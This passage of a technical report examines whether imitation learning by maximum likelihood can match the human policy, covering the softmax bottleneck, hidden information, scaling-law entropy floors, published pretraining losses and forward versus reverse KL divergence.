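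Recent work suggests that the limit matters less than the rank alone would imply. Godey and Artzi prove that a width of 2 is enough to approximate the probability of the most likely token in each context as closely as we like, for a vocabulary of any size. This is plausible because the tokens' vectors can be placed around a circle. A context vector that points at one of them then gives that token the highest logit, and making the context vector longer raises the token's probability. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The errors that the bottleneck causes can therefore fall on unlikely tokens, which contribute little to the expected log loss if the model doesn't underestimate their probabilities too badly.

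Izzo tested the bottleneck on real text by fitting otherwise unconstrained logits of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, to the observed next-token frequencies in about 84,000 contexts. The fit came much closer to the frequencies than even the largest trained model did. If rank had been the main obstacle, the fit should have been about as bad as the models. As Izzo points out, though, a model has to fit vastly more than 84,000 contexts at once, and the low-rank structure might not persist at that scale. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports low-rank structure in models' logits over longer sequences too, but human text could still have a higher rank.

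Width seems to matter where many tokens are plausible. Zucchet and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a width of 2k is enough to represent every uniform distribution over k tokens. They also trained small transformers on artificial text with known next-token probabilities. Wider models did much better than narrower ones in ambiguous contexts, and about the same in contexts with only one possible next token.

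Even when the bottleneck doesn't rule out the right policy, it can obstruct training. The error signal passes back through the output layer, which compresses it from one number per vocabulary token to d numbers. Godey and Artzi found that this removes 95% to 99% of the signal's magnitude in five families of models. They then trained language models with 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 needed one-sixteenth as much data as the one with rank 32 to reach the same loss. In another experiment, every sequence was a single repeated symbol. A width of 2 is enough for this language in principle, but with 131,072 symbols, a transformer of width 576 failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried.

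The divergence is unlikely to reach exactly zero on natural text, because the human log-probabilities would have to fit the rank limit perfectly. But the evidence so far suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from the rest of the network and its training, not the rank limit.

### The imitator must see what people saw

Suppose drivers always brake when they hear a siren, but the record contains camera images and no sound. In visual context x, there is a siren 10% of the time, and drivers brake 5% of the time when there isn't one. The record then shows braking in 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of cases, so the human policy is p(brake | x) = 0.145. An imitator can match this exactly and have a divergence of zero, but it will fail to brake for most sirens and sometimes brake for no visible reason.

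To measure what is missing, write U for the hidden information and p(a | x, u) for what people do given everything they know. For any imitator q that sees only x,

ln [p(a | x, u) / q(a | x)] = ln [p(a | x, u) / p(a | x)] + ln [p(a | x) / q(a | x)]

Averaging over contexts, hidden information and human actions gives

average KL from the fully informed policy = I(A; U | X) + expected KL from the human policy p(a | x)

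The first term on the right, I(A; U | X), is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing U helps to predict the action once x is known. It doesn't depend on q, so the best imitator can only set the second term to zero, which it does by averaging over the hidden information. The remaining divergence is 0.235 nats in the siren example. A larger network or a longer record of the same kind won't reduce it, but adding sound to the recordings will. It is zero if the context already reveals U, for instance if the camera shows the flashing lights whenever there is a siren.

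### When an imitator's own actions become evidence

Hidden information can also cause an imitator to draw false conclusions from what it has just done. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that somebody had told the expert where to look.

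A model trained on this record is a perfect predictor of the expert. Before the expert chooses, the model assigns each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty. This is correct because the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there.

When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then predicts a prize with the same certainty. But a random choice gives no information about where the prize is, so the right probability is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

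The error comes from updating on the wrong thing. After someone takes action a and sees outcome o, the model's implied probabilities for the hidden state u are proportional to

P(u) × P(a | u) × P(o | u, a)

The middle factor is the evidence that the choice provides about u. It belongs there when the expert chose, because the expert knew u, but not when the imitator chose without knowing u. In causal inference, the imitator's action is an intervention, written do(a), and not an observation.

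This also limits the previous section's argument about sequences. The environment's probabilities cancelled there because people and the imitator acted in the same environment, but they don't cancel with hidden information. The expert always finds a prize in the box it opens, while the imitator finds one half the time. The imitator matches the human policy at the only step where it acts, so its expected KL divergence is zero. But each of the expert's two sequences has a probability of ½ when the expert plays and ¼ when the imitator plays, so the sequence-level divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the general case, in which demonstrations come from an observational distribution, the imitator's actions produce an interventional one, and hidden variables can make the two differ substantially.

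A language model that writes a document on its own avoids this mismatch, because its environment only appends the chosen token. If every next-token probability is right, the distribution over whole documents is right too. The mismatch returns when a customer, a search engine or a compiler responds to the model's output. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps returning to that claim after the customer corrects it. In human text, a flat statement about a menu is good evidence about the menu, because the writer has usually seen it. A model that sampled the statement has no such evidence, but if it follows the human conditional probabilities, it continues as if the statement were reliable.

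The proposed solution is to condition on what the environment returns and treat the model's own past actions as interventions. The model samples a guess about u from its probabilities given those observations, then acts as the expert would if the guess were true. Under broad conditions, this converges to the expert's policy. But it requires knowing the causal structure, and a record of boxes and their contents doesn't show that the expert had inside information.

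*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) includes hidden variables that neither the imitator nor the expert can see, such as noise that affects both the state and the action. The human policy p(a | x) then includes correlations that aren't the expert's response to x, and an imitator with zero divergence reproduces them. The paper's target is instead what the expert would do if someone placed them in a given state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) allows the hidden variables to change during an episode, whereas some earlier methods assumed they stay fixed.

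### The target is a population

Suppose one annotator always chooses A, another always chooses B, and each supplies half of the data. The human policy is the mixture of the two, which gives each action 50%. An imitator that does the same has a divergence of zero from the mixture and 0.693 nats from each annotator. This is the hidden-information formula again, with the annotator's identity as U. Adding the annotator's name to the context would let the imitator match both people exactly.

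Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write such a mixed target as a weighted average:

p(a | x) = Σᵢ g(i | x) fᵢ(a | x)

Here fᵢ is the policy of person i, and g(i | x) is the probability that person i is the one acting in context x. The weights depend on the context because people choose what to write about. As a result, a perfect imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the comments in their own field. On questions split evenly between the fields, each person would be right 60% of the time, while the imitator would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time.

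This advantage disappears if everyone is equally likely to act in every context. The imitator's expected score is then the average of the individual scores, which can't exceed the highest one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* and show how to exceed this limit by changing the imitator after training.

They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in transcripts of online chess games. Each model learned only from players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw neither the board nor the ratings. To estimate the models' own ratings, the researchers had each of them play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths.

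The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 outperformed those players only at low temperatures. A temperature τ sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it chooses an action, normally by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the policy is unchanged, at τ = 0.5 a 70/30 policy becomes 84/16, and close to zero the model nearly always takes its top choice. At τ = 0.001, both models reached ratings of around 1500.

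Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of three mistakes 20% of the time. A perfect imitator also chooses the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it chooses the best move every time, because the mistakes are split three ways and none is as common as the best move. If 60% of players made the same mistake, the low-temperature model would always make it too.

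The chess data fit this account. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, it also raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this pattern if the main benefit came from avoiding occasional blunders.

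The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The researchers hypothesise that stronger players' errors are less varied, so a vote removes fewer of them. In common positions, moves were indeed least diverse in the data from players rated up to 1500. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were only three models and the diversity measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

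Abreu and colleagues tested the voting explanation more directly, using simulated experts whose errors were independent by design. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text by 100 of these experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its top choice, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

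None of this contradicts Gibbs' inequality. The low-temperature player is a better chess player and a worse imitator.

### What model-written text does to the target

Maximum likelihood treats everything in the record as human. If models wrote a share s of the actions in some context, following a policy m, then the imitator's target there is

(1 − s) × p(a | x) + s × m(a | x)

Suppose people choose A 70% of the time, models choose it 90% of the time, and models wrote 20% of the data. The imitator is then trained to choose A 74% of the time. If it does so exactly, its divergence is zero from the data but 0.004 nats from the human policy. Model-written text also changes how often each context occurs, and so how heavily errors in that context are weighted.

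The shift can grow from one generation of models to the next. Zucchet and colleagues note that model-written text makes up a growing share of training data and that developers often sample in ways that favour likely tokens. A loss of diversity could then compound until the models collapse.

In a simple example, humans choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, each generation of models learns its target perfectly, and developers sample its text at a temperature of 0.5. If models write all of the next generation's data, the probability of A rises to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%. If half of each generation's data is fresh human text, the probability levels off at about 83%. With 80% human text, it levels off at about 74%. The human text pulls each target back towards 70%, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove it. At a temperature of 1, perfect learners would add no distortion.

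### The minimum must be attained

The divergence can also approach zero without any setting of the parameters reaching it. Suppose people always choose A over B, and a softmax model gives A a logit that is z higher than B's. The model's probability for A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so its divergence is

−ln [1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)] = ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

| Logit gap z | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
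| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |

Every increase in z lowers the divergence, but no finite z brings it to zero. The model class contains policies as close to the human policy as we like, but not the human policy itself. If people chose A only 99% of the time, the divergence would reach zero at z = ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

The same problem is well known in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose everyone who studied for more than five hours passed an exam and everyone who studied for less failed. We can model the probability of passing after h hours as 1/(1 + e^(−w(h − 5))). Doubling any positive w moves every prediction closer to what happened, so no finite w is best. Data that a boundary can divide perfectly are called separable. If one student had studied for six hours and failed, the best w would be finite.

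*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) extends this result to text, where several tokens may follow a context but most never do. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the record may contain "doctor" and "lawyer" but not "run". Matching the record requires giving "run" a probability of exactly zero, but softmax with finite weights gives every token a positive probability. The log loss therefore stays above the entropy of the record.

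The divergence can still come arbitrarily close to zero under two conditions. First, some finite weights must give the tokens that do follow each context the right odds against each other. Second, the weights must be able to move in a direction that raises the scores of all those tokens relative to the others without changing the odds among them. Thrampoulidis proves that, for a linear output layer on fixed context vectors, gradient descent then drives the loss towards the entropy while the size of the weights grows without limit. It is sufficient for both conditions that the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives another sufficient condition, a width at least as large as the vocabulary. Large language models normally meet neither of these sufficient conditions, so for them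 the results describe an ideal case.

It is less clear whether the true human policy contains exact zeros than whether a record does. Yang and colleagues assume that the policy has none, to allow for errors and the flexibility of language. If every token has at least a tiny chance of appearing in every context, the ideal logits are large but finite. A finite record will still contain a great many zeros, and the optimiser uses only the record.

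The divergence also approaches the limit slowly. Zucchet and colleagues analyse a context with k equally likely next tokens in a large vocabulary, under an idealised version of gradient descent. Late in training, the divergence is roughly k/t, where t is training time, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. At any given time, a context with ten plausible tokens has about ten times the divergence of a context with one. In practice, training uses sampled tokens instead of the true probabilities, and the random noise eventually stops the divergence from falling before it reaches zero, unless only one token can follow. As expected, Zucchet and colleagues' small transformers kept giving some probability to words that never followed the context.

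## Can the training loss show how far a model is from the human policy?

The training loss alone can't show how far a model is from the human policy. Log loss on held-out text estimates the entropy of the human policy plus the model's expected KL divergence from it, and the total doesn't show how much comes from each. A loss of 1 nat per token could come from a perfect imitator of text with an entropy of 1 nat per token, or from a poor imitator of text with an entropy of 0.2. Researchers who generate artificial text know its entropy because they chose the probabilities. Nobody knows the entropy of human text, and most long contexts are too rare for anyone to estimate it by counting.

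### What we can know without the floor

For two models q and r, scored on the same text, the unknown entropy cancels:

loss(q) − loss(r) = [H + KL(p ‖ q)] − [H + KL(p ‖ r)] = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p ‖ r)

If q has an expected loss of 1.95 nats per token and r has 1.90, then r is closer to the human policy by 0.05 nats per token, whatever the floor is. On a finite sample this difference is an estimate, but it is usually more precise than either loss alone, because an unusually surprising document raises both losses.

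We can also put limits on the divergence itself. Neither the entropy nor the divergence can be negative, so any model's expected loss is an upper limit on the entropy. If r is the best model available, then

loss(q) − loss(r) ≤ KL(p ‖ q) ≤ loss(q)

For the best model the left-hand side is zero, so nothing here rules out that it is already perfect.

In terms of perplexity, the sum becomes the product e^H × e^KL. Halving the perplexity always means the divergence has fallen by ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A 10% cut in the loss has no such fixed meaning, because we don't know how much of the loss the model could have removed.

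These comparisons require the same text and the same units. Different models often use different tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 227.5 nats on a passage, which means they gave it the same probability. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 230, the losses per token are 0.91 and 0.99 nats. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the discrepancy.

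### Shannon's guessing experiment

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by asking a person to guess the next letter of a passage from the letters before it. The person kept guessing until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. The alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. When the person could see 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

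The numbers of guesses contain all the information in the text. Someone who would make exactly the same guesses in the same order could reconstruct the passage from the numbers alone. If gᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, this gives an upper limit on the entropy, and a related argument gives a lower one:

Σᵢ i × (gᵢ − gᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σᵢ gᵢ log₂ gᵢ

For example, suppose a language has two letters, and the next letter is certain in half of the contexts and splits 60/40 in the other half. A good guesser is right on the first guess 80% of the time. The limits are then 0.40 and 0.72 bits per letter, and the true entropy is 0.49.

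With 100 letters of context, Shannon's limits on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The lower limit assumes that the person guesses letters in order of their true probability. Any mistake in the order adds guesses and raises that limit, so the entropy could be below 0.6.

At roughly four characters per token, the range equals 1.7 to 3.6 nats per token. This is far too wide to show how close a modern model is to the human policy, since the losses that developers compare often differ by a few hundredths of a nat. Shannon's text also had no punctuation or capitals, and it was very different from the mixture of web pages, books and code that developers train models on.

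### The constant term in scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes. The most common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D, in this formula only, is the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are constants that the researchers choose to fit the results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. If the formula is right, and if an unlimited model with unlimited data would match people exactly, then E is the entropy floor and the other two terms add up to the divergence.

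Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models in the 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, and estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published chart, repeated the fit and estimated E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The DeepMind team confirmed that its optimiser had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them.

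For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, about the size of Chinchilla, the two fits give:

| Fit | E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the implied divergence is 0.227 nats in the first fit and 0.157 in the second, a difference of 45%. A small error in E causes a large relative error in the divergence, because the divergence is a small difference between two much larger numbers.

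*Chinchilla*'s advice on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust. But the best division depends only on the last two terms of the formula, so agreement about it doesn't help to determine E.

### Why E may not be the entropy

The newest work gives reasons to distrust any single value of E. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. They then extrapolated these curves to 300 times the largest training run. Within each set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation explains some of this spread, since the standard fits were 2% to 180%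 worse than the best achievable fit. But on synthetic data, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

A simple example shows how this affects E. Let x be the amount of compute relative to the smallest run, and compare two curves:

| x | 1.7 + 1.3/x^0.15 | 1.5 + 1.5/x^0.123 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.620 | 2.630 |
| 100 | 2.352 | 2.351 |
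| 1,000,000 | 1.864 | 1.774 |
| no limit | 1.700 | 1.500 |

The curves' floors differ by 0.2 nats, but the curves stay within about 0.01 nats of each other across the first hundredfold increase. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart only to within roughly 0.01 nats.

Both curves have the same functional form, and other forms widen the range further. The form that Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 has no constant term, so its predicted loss falls to zero as models and data grow. Zero can't be the true limit for human text, because people in the same context don't all write the same thing. The form can still describe the models that researchers have trained. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 form with Chinchilla's and reports smaller errors than Chinchilla's form in most of its tests. In the hardest extrapolation from one limited set of runs, its error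 was 1.57, against 9.82 for Chinchilla's form, but with the full set the errors were close, at 2.32 and 2.46. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) cites substantial evidence for Chinchilla's form but also lists several alternatives.

Even a perfect estimate of E would give only the lowest loss that one family of models can approach. If no model in that family can represent the human policy at any size, for instance because the models see only the last 2,000 tokens, E includes the remaining divergence. The family's true limit is therefore at or above the entropy, but an estimate of that limit can be too high or too low.

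E also depends on the body of text and the tokeniser, so human language has no single entropy per token. Source code is usually more predictable than conversation, and a tokeniser that makes longer tokens gives more uncertainty per token.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which are models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, and proposed it as a metric that developers could share for safety standards. The test text is a fixed held-out set from OpenAI's own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives three of the values. The limits in the last column follow from the inequality above, if we treat the values as comparable and the third model as the best available:

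| Model | Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Perplexity | Limits on the divergence (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.23 to 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 0.15 to 0.91 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 0 to 0.76 |

All three losses are far below Chinchilla's E of 1.69, but that constant isn't a lower bound for them because it describes different text and a different tokeniser. The human policy here is only the way OpenAI's programmers write code. If AI systems wrote some of that code, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the mixture, and a low divergence partly reflects similarity to other models.

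Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The annual decline in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

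The floor is constant for a fixed text, so if the measurements are comparable, the divergence fell at exactly these rates. The share of the remaining gap that the models closed depends on the floor, which is the entropy of the code. Between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, the divergence fell by 0.15 nats. That is 25% of the gap if the entropy is 0.3 nats per token and 71% if it is 0.7, and the published losses are consistent with both. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, which presupposes a floor no higher than that.

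The slope of the loss curve doesn't show where the entropy floor is either. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separated them. Later models had much lower losses, so that plateau was not the entropy floor. Under the standard formula, steady percentage growth in parameters and data makes the loss fall by less each year, so a sevenfold acceleration in that fall requires faster growth or better methods. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that both contributed, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then the accumulated research and spare computing power took effect together. That explanation is plausible, but the loss curve can't confirm it.

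Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Researchers could then at least try to fit a scaling law, though the models probably differ too much in design for one curve to describe them all.

The measurements are also in doubt. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published values may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser splits the code into fewer tokens, the change raised the loss per token and hid some of the progress before 2026. The early slope would then be too flat and the acceleration overstated. However, the change came too early to explain the fall in 2026 itself.

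In December 2026, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. A lower loss at one company therefore doesn't show that its models are closer to the human policy. To compare the models, the companies would have to score them on the same text, which neither had trained on, and divide each model's total loss by the text's length in characters.

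Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so neither curve shows how far the deployed models have since moved from the human policy.

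## Which policy is chosen when none in the class matches the human?

When the model class doesn't contain the human policy, maximum likelihood still converges, as the data grow, to the member of the class with the smallest expected KL divergence from the human policy, provided that member is unique. This best-fitting policy may regularly do things that no person does. Over long sequences, another member of the class can be much closer to human behaviour by other measures.

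### The projection theorem

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens to a maximum-likelihood estimate when the true distribution lies outside the chosen family. Does the estimate still converge, and does the limit mean anything? Most of the answer already existed. Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*, trace it to Huber, who proved convergence under mild conditions in 1967, and Akaike, who pointed out five years later that the limit minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution. White brought these ideas into one framework and called the method quasi-maximum likelihood. For imitation, the result is

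θ̂ₙ → θ*, where θ* minimises Σₓ d(x) KL(p(· | x) ‖ q_θ(· | x))

Here θ̂ₙ is the maximum-likelihood setting for a record of n actions. By the identity given earlier in the report, the average log-likelihood at each θ converges to −(H + D), whether or not the class contains the human policy. If a single θ minimises D and the convergence is uniform over θ, then θ̂ₙ converges to that minimiser.

The Stanford lecture notes call the limit the KL projection of the true distribution onto the model, and Fortunati and colleagues call θ* the pseudo-true parameter. In both, the theorem assumes a unique minimum, and the next section covers when that assumption holds. The textbook version also assumes independent observations, but the words of a document depend on each other. *Non-asymptotic bounds for quasi-MLE, misspecified models, and dependence under group sequential sampling* (2026) restates a later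 result of White's that covers dependent data.

The context weights d(x) can affect the optimum when the class doesn't contain the human policy, because a better fit in one context can then mean a worse fit in another. If the class does contain the human policy, that policy minimises the divergence in every context at once, whatever the weights. Take the model that conditions only on the previous word, in the language of "bread and butter" and "north and south". If 80% of the phrases are "bread and butter", the model's best policy after "and" is 80% "butter" and 20% "south", even when the phrase began with "north". Adding travel guides that often contain "north and south" to the training text would make the model more likely to complete "bread and" with "south".

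### Which human averages the best-fitting policy matches

For one common type of model, we can say exactly what the projection preserves. In a conditional exponential family, the policy has the form

q_θ(a | x) = exp(θ · T(x, a)) / Z_θ(x)

where T(x, a) is a list of numerical features of the context and action, θ has one weight for each feature, and Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Domke (2020), in *Moment-Matching Conditions for Exponential Families with Conditioning or Hidden Data*, derives the condition for the optimum in two steps. The derivative of ln Z_θ(x) with respect to θ is the model's own average of the features in context x, so

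derivative of ln q_θ(a | x) = T(x, a) − Σ_b q_θ(b | x) T(x, b)

At the optimum, the average of this derivative over the human data is zero, which gives

Σₓ d(x) Σₐ p(a | x) T(x, a) = Σₓ d(x) Σₐ q_θ*(a | x) T(x, a)

The best-fitting policy therefore has the same average for every feature as people do. Both averages use human contexts, because the model has no distribution of its own over contexts. For the averages to match, the optimum must be at a finite θ inside the allowed range.

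For example, suppose a model predicts whether a driver brakes from z, the number of hazards in view, and sets the log-odds of braking to θz. Its only feature is z if the driver brakes and 0 otherwise. Half of the contexts have one hazard, and drivers brake in 80% of them. The other half have two hazards, and drivers brake in 90% of those. The human average of the feature is

0.5 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.3

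The best fit is θ ≈ 1.195, which gives braking probabilities of 76.8% and 91.6%. Both are wrong, but the feature's average is still 1.3, the same as for people. The overall braking rate isn't a feature, so the fit doesn't have to match it, and the model's rate is slightly off, at 84.2% instead of 85%. Adding a constant term to the log-odds would make the braking rate a feature. The model would then have two parameters for two contexts and could match people exactly.

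If 90% of contexts had one hazard, the best fit would move to 79.2% and 93.6%. It would be more accurate in the common context and less accurate in the rare one, although drivers would not have changed their behaviour in either.

A similar condition applies to the output layer of a language model. With the rest of the network held fixed, the layer is an exponential family whose features are the entries of the context vector h(x), one set for each token. If the layer shares no weights with the rest of the network and training has fully converged without a penalty on large weights, then for each token, the average of h(x) weighted by that token's probability is the same for the model as for the text. If the layer also has a constant term for each token, the model's average probability for each token equals that token's frequency in the text. A model can satisfy these conditions and still be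 badly wrong in some contexts, because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged across contexts.

### Two ways round an obstacle

Bell curves form an exponential family with the features a and a², so fitting one by maximum likelihood matches only the mean and variance of human actions.

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, at steering position 0. Half of the drivers steer left around it, to exactly −1, and half steer right, to exactly +1. A single bell curve fitted by maximum likelihood then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it is centred on the obstacle and is about 1.65 times as high there as at −1 or +1.

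To compare the two directions of KL divergence, we need a human distribution with some spread. Let each group of drivers follow a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and count any position between −0.5 and 0.5 as a crash. The table compares two policies:

| Policy | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 1.02 | 0.94 | 3.71 | 38% |
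| Centre +1, standard deviation 0.2 | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.6% |

Drivers crash 0.6% of the time. The first policy, the best single bell curve under forward KL, crashes about 60 times as often. The second policy gives almost no probability to the left turn, which people make half of the time, so its forward KL is high. Its reverse KL is only ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and a curve centred on −1 would do equally well.

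In many robotics models the width of the curve is fixed. With the standard deviation held at 0.2, the maximum-likelihood centre is still 0, and the policy crashes almost 99% of the time. The usual standard error for the centre, 0.2/√n for n recordings, is also too small because it assumes that the model is correct. The sandwich estimator, which the Stanford notes derive for misspecified models, uses the actual spread of the data and gives 1.02/√n, about five times as much.

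*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on training fast video generators, gives the exact price that reverse KL puts on ignoring part of the data. Suppose the target is a mixture of groups that don't overlap, and the model covers only group j, which makes up a share π_j of the target. Then

KL(model ‖ target) = KL(model ‖ group j) − ln π_j

If 60% of drivers turned right, a model covering only that group would have a divergence of 0.51 nats, and one covering only the left-turning group would have a divergence of 0.92 nats. If the model can fit either group equally well, minimising the divergence therefore favours the larger one. But if the larger group is hard to fit, covering a smaller and simpler one may give a lower divergence. The formula contains no other penalty for leaving a group out.

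The same thing happens in text with a model that predicts each word from only the previous one. If people write "bread and butter" and "north and south" equally often, the best such model under forward KL writes "bread and south" or "north and butter" half the time, though no person writes either. Under reverse KL, measured over whole phrases, the best model always writes "bread and butter" or always writes "north and south".

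### Does reversing the divergence help in practice?

In 2019, Ke and colleagues used the obstacle to argue for reverse KL in imitation learning. They tested the argument on problems small enough to calculate every policy's divergence exactly. In one problem, an expert chose between two actions with equal probability and never took a third. The model class had three policies. Two of them each stuck to a single one of the expert's actions, while the third policy chose each of the expert's actions with probability ε and otherwise took the action the expert never took.

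Minimising forward KL selected the third policy, because each of the other two gives zero probability to an action the expert takes, which makes its forward divergence infinite. If ε is 0.1, the third policy takes the forbidden action 80% of the time, and its forward divergence is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 nats. Minimising reverse KL selected one of the two policies that always copy an expert action. Minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as the adversarial method GAIL does, selected the third policy in the main test, but the result depends on ε.

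The second problem was a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the centre, which the expert passed sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. Minimising reverse KL again gave a policy that followed one of the expert's routes, while minimising either of the other two divergences gave a compromise between the routes.

Ke and colleagues also compared their reverse-KL method with GAIL on six simulated robot tasks. Reverse KL earned a higher reward on three tasks and about the same on the other three. The demonstrations came from a trained policy with only one way of doing each task, so we can learn little from these results about the obstacle problem. Both methods also trained unreliably until the researchers added some of the true reward to the objective, and an imitator wouldn't normally have access to that reward.

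A richer model class avoids the choice between crashing and ignoring half of the drivers. A mixture of two bell curves contains the human policy in the steering example, so the forward and reverse divergences can both be zero. Dividing the steering range into small intervals and predicting a probability for each also matches the human policy, to within the width of an interval. Robotics researchers now often use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through many small steps and can represent several separate peaks. But the policy also needs enough information to keep to the same side from one moment to the next. If it has no memory and the view hasn't changed, it samples a side again and switches half of the time.

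In language modelling, most of the evidence about the two directions comes from distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher whose probabilities are known. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL was the standard objective in early work and that recent methods increasingly favour reverse KL because it performs better. Two other papers give an explanation that resembles the obstacle example. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that forward KL may spread a small student's probability too widely, and *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) warns that a student less expressive than its teacher may settle on an average of the teacher's behaviours.

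Reverse KL has drawbacks too. The first of these papers proposes a variant that balances fidelity and diversity better than ordinary reverse KL does. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that reverse KL normally makes a student less random than its teacher, but can make it more random, as forward KL would, when the gap between the two is too large. The paper's experiments with large language models didn't show this reversal on average.

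Forward KL did much better when the student had to learn something new. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, in both directions:

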